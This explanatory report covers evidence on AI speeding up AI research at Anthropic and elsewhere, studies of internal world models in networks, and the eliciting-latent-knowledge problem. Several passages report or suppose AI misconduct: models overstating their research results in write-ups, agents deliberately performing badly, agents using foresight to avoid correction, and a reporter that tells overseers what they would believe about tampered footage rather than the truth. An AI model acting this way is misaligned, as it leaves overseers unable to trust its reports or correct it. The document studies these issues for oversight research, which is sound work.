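That interval covers only the statistical error in one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and METR has two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

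The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models also make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump with the usual pace before and after it, as one could from the public models alone.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other causes probably contributed in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, which fits Kaplan's later statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fairly little compute to train. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, or about 0.7, and without it Anthropic would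 be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's estimate is therefore slightly weaker than the claim that AI has doubled the pace.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR's team found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

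Outsiders can therefore argue about the 1.9, because they can see roughly how METR got it, but they have almost no basis for questioning the 80%. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind a finding that matters a great deal to overseers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). To dispute this, outsiders would first need to know which bottlenecks METR considered. Even the redacted evidence may not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

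Anthropic did not give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report either. In a letter to the committee's chair on 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but said the withheld information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The second reason is serious because publishing better ways to speed up AI research would make the problem worse. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for which reason.

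How far to trust METR's judgement depends partly on its independence from Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

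Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic's own figure of about 6% of its research compute going to safety in one week of July remains unconfirmed.

### Anthropic's own figures

In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Company executives have given figures of 90% or more, which also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that no person wrote by hand.

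The same essay describes a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

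This is a large gain in one skill, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Anthropic points out that the result depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Code that experts have already tuned has much less waste to remove. AlphaEvolve's best-known improvement to Gemini's training cut training time by 1%.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. The test had four stages:

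1. Researchers collected 129 moments from real working sessions in which a colleague had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour.
2. They showed a model only the work before the detour.
3. The model proposed what to do next.
4. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better.

Claude Opus 4.5 beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because there were so few moments, each figure could be off by eight or nine points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

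A footnote to the essay changes the picture considerably. On a control set of 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose both figures applied to the same model, and let *b* be the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours. The model would make the better choice more than half the time only if

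$$0.64\,b+0.20\,(1-b)>0.5,\quad\text{that is, if } b>0.68$$

The test shows that newer models are better at helping people recover from bad decisions, which is useful. It doesn't show that they make better decisions than people overall, because a researcher at Anthropic is unlikely to get two decisions in three wrong.

The most quoted figure is the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced the figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full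 autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

"Leads" means a person gives a high-level request, Claude does most of the work, and the person checks the result. In *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, the journalist 吕 (2026) repeats Anthropic's example of a data pipeline that fails overnight. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a fix, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

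A jump from 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change in how people work. If Claude was already close to leading many kinds of task, a modest improvement would be enough to reclassify them all at once. Anthropic admits that the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective, and Claude itself did the classifying. The finding that no work was fully autonomous is easier to believe, since a company could hardly overlook such work.

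### From eight times the code to faster research

The eightfold rise in code per engineer needs more interpretation than any of these figures. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies about research. The simplest version of Kwa's model is

$$U=M^{\alpha}$$

Here *M* is how many times more code each person produces, α is the share of a researcher's time once spent coding, and *U* is how many times more research each person gets done. If coding took half the time, eight times the code gives $8^{0.5}\approx 2.8$ times the research. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other work can replace each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. The true figure could be higher, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code.

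The bigger difficulty is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for the same kind of task, with a wide margin of error. People also have AI write code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The table applies each discount. Only the middle column uses Kwa's assumption about coding time, and the other two show how much the results depend on it.

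| Rise in useful code | Coding was 30% of the job | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times, counting every line | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times, after allowing for wordiness | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.7 times, after Rush's discounts | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 for each researcher and thinks it is probably above 2, though others at METR disagree. The company as a whole speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power. If the overall pace rises with labour to the power of 0.55, an exponent the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, 2.8 times the work per researcher gives about 1.8 times the overall pace. That is close to METR's 1.9, but the agreement shouldn't count for much, since the code figure is from the second quarter of 2026 and both exponents are guesses. Cotra makes different assumptions and puts the speed-up in labour at about ten times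 for a similar overall pace.

Researchers' own estimates don't reliably show how much AI speeds up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelve times. But developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown result is out of date, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

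A survey can also make the risk look smaller than it is. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence.

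### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The measure doesn't rely on code counts or opinions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and had reached three hours by August 2025 with GPT-5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours in November 2026 and found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year.

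A 27-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of finishing a job that takes a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days, when success can be checked. It does not mean that the model can work unsupervised for that long. Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain, because testers have few very long tasks and sometimes have to guess how long a person would need. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By then, the model was completing nearly every task in the test. METR has since added harder tasks, which helps until models can complete nearly all of those too.

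OpenAI's experience with its own research suggests that ordinary work can be very different from a test. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to 吕, people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours, and the system is weakest at deciding what to do. The four-hour and 27-hour figures may not be measured in the same way. Even so, one would expect a large gap between a test with a fixed goal and a project whose goal keeps shifting.

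METR's update includes tasks that depend more on judgement, and the results are much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. Models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may be temporary.

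The difference probably arises because training works best where a computer can check the answer, which is also the reason for Salvaggio's doubts. It might take months to find out whether a new research direction works. The advantage on checkable tasks also limits what METR's 1.9 can show, because the benchmarks in Anthropic's index favour the kind of task on which models improve fastest.

### Two tests of original research

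In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

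The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, while most ideas that human researchers try fail. A team of people given the same budget and instruction might have failed too. An AI company can also spend far more than Epoch AI did, and it needs only a few of its attempts to succeed.

Both models in the test also overstated their results when they wrote them up. This is more troubling for oversight, because a manager who read only the write-ups would have believed that the research had gone better than it had.

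*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports the experiment that Salvaggio cites against sealed loops of self-improvement. The experiment covered only two research questions, and the original researchers rejected the agents' results on both. The agents fell short on judgement, not engineering, which matches METR's results on judgement tasks and OpenAI's description of its own system.

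METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic told it of "signs of life". AI can still double the pace of development just by implementing and testing ideas, if good ideas are fairly common and most of the delay lies in testing them. Anthropic argues that the field mostly works this way: developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and major new ideas arrive years apart.

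### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI produce much of this evidence and are not neutral about it. Anthropic published most of its figures in the months before it sold shares to the public. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Investors who pay for that growth need a reason to think it will continue, such as self-improving AI. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has said that recursive self-improvement is becoming the core investment case for spending on AI, which current revenue does not yet support.

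A company may also have a reason to report less acceleration than it sees. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a threshold, and its public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

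The companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate the speedup, so applying a simple discount to their numbers won't correct them. Evidence that counts against the company publishing it deserves more weight, such as the 20% result on Anthropic's control set or OpenAI's admission about long tasks. METR's estimate deserves more weight than any of the companies' own, even with its wide range, because METR saw the private data and had no payment that depended on the result.

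### Which steps AI has taken over

AI now does most of the work of carrying out AI research. It writes most of the code, runs and debugs experiments, and tunes programs towards a fixed score, often faster than any person could. People still do most of the work of choosing questions worth answering and thinking of new approaches, and much of the work of deciding whether a result is right and what to build on it. The division is less clear when choosing the next step in an investigation. Claude can suggest a sensible one when the work has stalled, but it is not yet a good replacement for a researcher who is on the right track.

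Oversight happens at the end of the loop, where the volume of work has become a problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, AI agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even outside the technical teams, employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that summarise and monitor the agents, so they increasingly review descriptions of the work instead of the work itself.

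Anthropic has already automated much of the checking of its AI agents, according to monitoring figures it published in September. About 30,000 agents were working inside the company at any moment, and they made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic system checked each action beforehand and blocked about 0.002% of them. Other automatic systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and narrowed these to about 50, or one in 2,000, for people to read.

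## Whether AI systems build internal models of the world

The transcripts that reach Anthropic's staff record what an agent wrote and did. To judge how it would act in an untested situation, overseers would also need to know what it expects its actions to cause. The bank's agent should handle a new kind of payment sensibly if it has an accurate internal model of the payment system. If it has only learned which edits usually follow which requests, it may pass every test and then fail unexpectedly.

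### Reading a network, then editing it

As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a world model in these numbers in two steps:

1. They train a probe, a small program that takes the activations and answers a question about the world, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. They check its answers on examples it has not seen.
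2. They change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether the output changes as it would if the world itself had changed.

The second step is necessary because a network can carry information that it never uses. The bank agent's activations might reveal which country a customer lives in because the customer's address is in the input, even if that information doesn't affect any payment.

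### The Othello experiment

The best-known use of this method involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random but legal games, each written as a list of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, and the training did not reward winning. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without the games that began with it. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

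The researchers then looked for the state of the board in the network's activations. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Because a flexible probe might work out the board itself from traces of the moves, the researchers also tried it on an untrained network. It got about 26% wrong there, which suggests that the trained network had already worked out most of the board.

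In the second step, the researchers changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the model was not simply recalling similar games.

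A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works after all if it asks a slightly different question. The network does not label discs as black or white. It labels them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so a disc that keeps its colour changes its label when the turn passes to the other player. A linear probe for these labels was up to 99.6% accurate, while one for black and white reached only about 75%. Editing the board also became much simpler:

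$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a given square, and α sets the strength of the edit. This one addition reduced the average to 0.10 errors per case.

The network's internal model of the board only partly explains its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves before its activations contained the complete board. It probably uses some shortcuts when the board is nearly full, alongside its internal model.

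### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

The Othello network represents the current state of its world. To plan, a system also needs to predict what each action will do to that state. Researchers use "world model" for both, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, used the predictive sense. For these researchers at Google DeepMind, a world model gives the probability that a particular action in one state will lead to another. They proved that anyone can recover such a model from the choices of an agent that is good enough at a wide range of long-term goals. The theorem assumes that:

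- the world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change;
- the agent sees the whole state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action;
- the agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal;
- the agent accepts goals made of up to *n* steps in a fixed order, including goals that offer a choice between two sequences;
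- for each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the payment network accepts a resubmitted payment with some fixed probability that the engineers don't know. They tell the agent to resubmit payments 100 times and aim for either at most 20 acceptances or more than 20. The agent must commit to one of these goals with its first action, and a competent agent will choose the more likely one. The engineers then repeat the offer with 21, 22 and so on in place of 20. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at about 30, the acceptance rate must be about 30%. Repeating this for every state and action produces the whole model without anyone having to look inside the agent.

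If *P* is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, the error is at most

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an event happens half the time and an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one. The estimate of the event's probability may be off by up to 24 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, but by at most about 7 if it can handle 101. The longer the goals an agent can achieve, the more accurate its model must be. But for an event with a probability of 1%, the estimate for the 101-step agent can still be off by 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned about rare events, which might include the kind of fraud that most concerns a bank.

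"Contain" here means only that the agent's choices hold enough information for someone to rebuild the model. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent consults the model or plans with it. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would contain a world model in this sense. The method also recovers how the world actually behaves, which may differ from what the agent expects.

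A second theorem shows that even a perfect agent need not contain a model of the world if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. In that case, nobody could recover a model from the agent's choices.

Real agents do not meet the assumptions exactly. In a test world with 20 states, the researchers' agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption of competence. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to worlds that agents cannot fully observe. These results give good reason to expect world models in agents that succeed at long and varied tasks, but they don't prove that any particular commercial agent has one.

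### Street maps

The strongest contrary evidence comes from networks that predict very well but seem to have no coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on directions for Manhattan taxi rides, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The next turn the networks predicted was nearly always legal. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time.

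A high share of legal moves can be weak evidence that a system has an internal model of the board. The same paper describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

The researchers therefore used harder tests. One checked whether a network recognized that two routes ending at the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, have the same legal continuations. A network with a perfect map would score 1, but the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the rides of their best network, which had trained on random wandering. The map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. In a test of detours,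 the shortest-route network produced valid rides 99% of the time in normal conditions, but only 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the network rated least likely.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map of Manhattan in the activations of the network trained on random wandering. This is the most detailed evidence from 2026 of a world model. A probe could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Given the network's position and a turn, another probe identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

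They also showed that the network uses the map. In an edit they call teleportation, they replaced the signal for the taxi's current intersection with the signal for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when they inserted the signal for a random intersection, and never without an edit.

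The network's map was so bad because the network sometimes misidentified its position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their signals overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for matching routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The repair was only partial, but it is good evidence that much of the problem was in identifying the current position.

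That explanation does not apply to the networks that trained on more direct routes. The table combines the results of the two studies. In the third column, each turn had a 10% chance of becoming a detour.

| Routes used in training | Score for matching routes to the same place | Valid rides with detours | Intersections a probe can reliably identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 6% | 13% |
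| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 0.05 | 4% | 17% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The original conclusion therefore holds for two of the three networks. The difference seems to come mostly from the training data, perhaps because a wandering taxi passes through each intersection in many more ways. The 2024 tests found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games kept making legal moves after forced moves, while one trained on a much smaller set of championship games failed immediately. This is slightly worrying because much of the text companies train on records people acting with a purpose, though that text is also far more varied than taxi rides.

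### Orbits

Planetary motion allows a sharper test because two different models predict it well. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, while Isaac Newton explained them by a force that also applies to many other problems. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

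They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already worked with Newton's law should have needed few examples to do this. They call this kind of test an inductive bias probe, because it measures which rules a network tends to follow when it has to generalise from a small amount of data. The network did badly. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's law and one of the five are:

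$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

In the second formula, the force does not depend on the distance *r* at all.

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the retraining destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment and also applied a linear probe to the original network without retraining it. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network. Every star in the retraining data had the same mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance while fitting this narrow set. But a correlation of 0.91 leaves about a sixth of the variation unexplained, so the original network had at best an approximation of Newton's law.

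Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the network's design. The original had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring bins were close in space. Liu's team used continuous numbers instead and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With two, a probe recovered the force almost exactly (an R² of about 0.999). With 100, a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse equally well but the force less accurately (about 0.9). The 100-position network also made better predictions.

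A network that doesn't represent Newton's force may therefore still have a coherent world model, in this case Kepler's. Someone who probed it only for the force would wrongly conclude that it had no world model. The reply from Internò and colleagues also implies that if an AI keeps retraining itself, a representation that engineers have learned to read may not survive the next round of training.

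All of these networks were small and did only one task. Evidence about general language models is patchier. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle, but when two descriptions left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about what could follow from each. GPT-4 is now very old, and the test looked only at its answers. In the taxi experiment, looking only at answers made a good map look like a bad one. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that language models can form a representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it.

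### World models, goals and oversight

A world model predicts what will happen, while a goal determines which outcome a system works towards. Suppose two agents at the bank both predict that renaming a database column will break the monthly report. The agent trained to keep reports running leaves the column alone, while the agent trained to tidy up names renames it. The engineers could not discover this difference by checking the accuracy of the agents' world models, because those models are identical.

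The experiments show a similar separation. The Othello network tracks the board but does not choose moves in order to win. The taxi network has a separate signal for the direction of its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed that signal, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. When they set the signal to north or south, the taxi went that way, using the same map.

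A world model does not in itself make a system hard to oversee either. The shortest-route network has a poor map, and an overseer who had tested it only on ordinary rides would not have known that a few detours would make it fail. If a network has an accurate map and uses it reliably, anyone who knows the streets can predict much of what it will do in new conditions. The map also gives engineers something specific to repair, as strengthening the position signal showed.

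A readable world model would also help engineers find out what an agent is pursuing. If the bank's agent deletes a table of payments, it may have wrongly predicted that a backup existed, or it may have foreseen the loss and deleted the table anyway. The first is a mistake about the world and the second is misalignment, so they need different corrections. Richens and colleagues point out that standard methods for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour need a world model as an input.

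They also suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them to check whether plans are safe. Some proposals for safer AI require a world model for this purpose. The extracted model would become more accurate as agents got better at long-term goals, which is also when their mistakes become more dangerous. But the theorem assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. A misaligned agent might pursue something else or deliberately perform badly, and the extracted model could then be wrong in the cases that matter most.

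An accurate world model can also make misalignment more dangerous. The realistic agent in the theorem by Everitt and his colleagues protects its goal because it can foresee the consequences of changing it. Similarly, an agent that can predict how its engineers will respond to a warning could use that prediction to help them or to avoid correction.

An AI's internal model helps overseers only if they can read it, which was unusually easy in these experiments. The researchers already had the board, the street map and the laws of motion, so they knew what to look for and could check the answers. Even then, in the board game experiments, they first looked for discs labeled black and white, when the network represented them as "mine" and "yours".

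## When a system's concepts differ from its overseers' concepts

The mismatch in the Othello network was easy to repair, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white. A more capable system might use concepts that people cannot convert so easily. Its overseers would then have to ask the system what it expects to happen, and would need a way to train it to answer honestly.

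### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe why this is hard. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, and their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many devices that people cannot follow the AI's plans, so they judge each plan by what a camera would show:

1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow.
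2. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The AI carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating.

A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but makes the camera keep showing it would rate as highly as one that protects the diamond. To predict the fake footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it has information about the tampering, and the problem is how to extract it.

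The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human concepts. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage.

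| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | No | Gone | Still there |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its total error, which one can write as

$$L(r)=\sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(r(x),h(x)\big)$$

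Here *D* is the set of training situations, *r*(*x*) is the reporter's answer, *h*(*x*) is the person's answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a difference between them. The truth does not appear in the formula. If people are right about everything in *D*, both reporters have zero penalty, so training provides no basis for choosing between them. If people get 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, training favours the human simulator because it copies their mistakes. Adding perfectly faked footage to the training data would increase this advantage, since people would label it wrongly.

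### Attempts to favour the direct translator

ARC tested ideas by having one side propose a training method and the other look for any case that would defeat it. One proposal was for a person to operate the vault, try to fool a colleague, and then label the result. The operator knows which trick was used, so they would correctly label some cases that an observer would get wrong. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating a better-informed person who checks for every trick people know. That reporter would still fail if the AI exploited, say, a property of transistors that depends on physics nobody understands.

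AI assistants could teach people more physics, but this helps only as far as people manage to learn it. Christiano and colleagues think learning everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing than training the predictor did. They also considered having people adopt whatever set of concepts predicts the footage best. In the worst case that set contains nothing corresponding to "diamond", so nobody could use it to answer the question.

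The other approach is to penalise the human simulator for how it works. It must contain a model of human thinking, so a penalty on complexity ought to count against it. But the translator gets longer as the predictor's model of the world gets more detailed, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. If the predictor tracks atoms, picking out a diamond among them may take more work than modelling a person. A penalty for relying on the last stages of the predictor's calculation also fails. If a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond, the predictor can calculate that people will be fooled before it calculates whether there will be a theft, so the human simulator can rely on an earlier stage than the translator.

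These worst-case failures show that training could produce a human simulator, but they give little evidence of how often it would. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up that invited outside solutions, acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Ordinary training might well produce an honest reporter, but its answers would look the same as a human simulator's in every case overseers could check. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* therefore looks instead for signs inside the predictor that the diamond is predicted to appear on camera for an unusual reason.

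### Goals that lose their meaning

A system's concepts can also differ from those of its own earlier version. An agent that plans needs a model of the world, and its designers may have defined its goal in terms of that model. If the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. The paper's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to reinterpret the goal before it can plan.

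De Blanc proposed translating the goal by matching the two pictures according to how they behave. In symbols,

$$U_{\text{new}}(s')=\sum_{s}\phi(s\mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

where φ is the probability that a state *s*′ in the new picture corresponds to a state *s* in the old one. The test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It discovers that there are five. A computer search for the best match paired the two ends with the two ends, and split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The right-hand end therefore scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so this goal survives intact.

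The same match works less well for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the new second place would score 1 and the middle would score about 0.5. The agent would then count standing in the middle as half a success. Its designers never specified this, and the original goal does not show whether they would agree. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models of the world.

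De Blanc wrote about agents that upgrade or replace their ontology, without discussing self-improvement as such, but self-improvement is one way an agent's ontology can change. Suppose the bank's agent protects customers' money by keeping certain account balances from falling unexpectedly. It trains a successor that predicts payments better by tracking webs of obligations between companies, and this successor has no separate representation of an account. Someone has to decide what "protect the accounts" now means. If the agent decides, the engineers can check its decision only by understanding both sets of concepts. The agent may be no better placed to judge than they are, because even the "realistic" agent cannot score a change by its present goal if the predicted results are described in terms the goal does not cover.

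The engineers' tools can fail in the same way. A probe that detected "fraud" in the old agent may detect nothing meaningful in the new one, just as retraining the orbit network damaged a representation that researchers could previously read.

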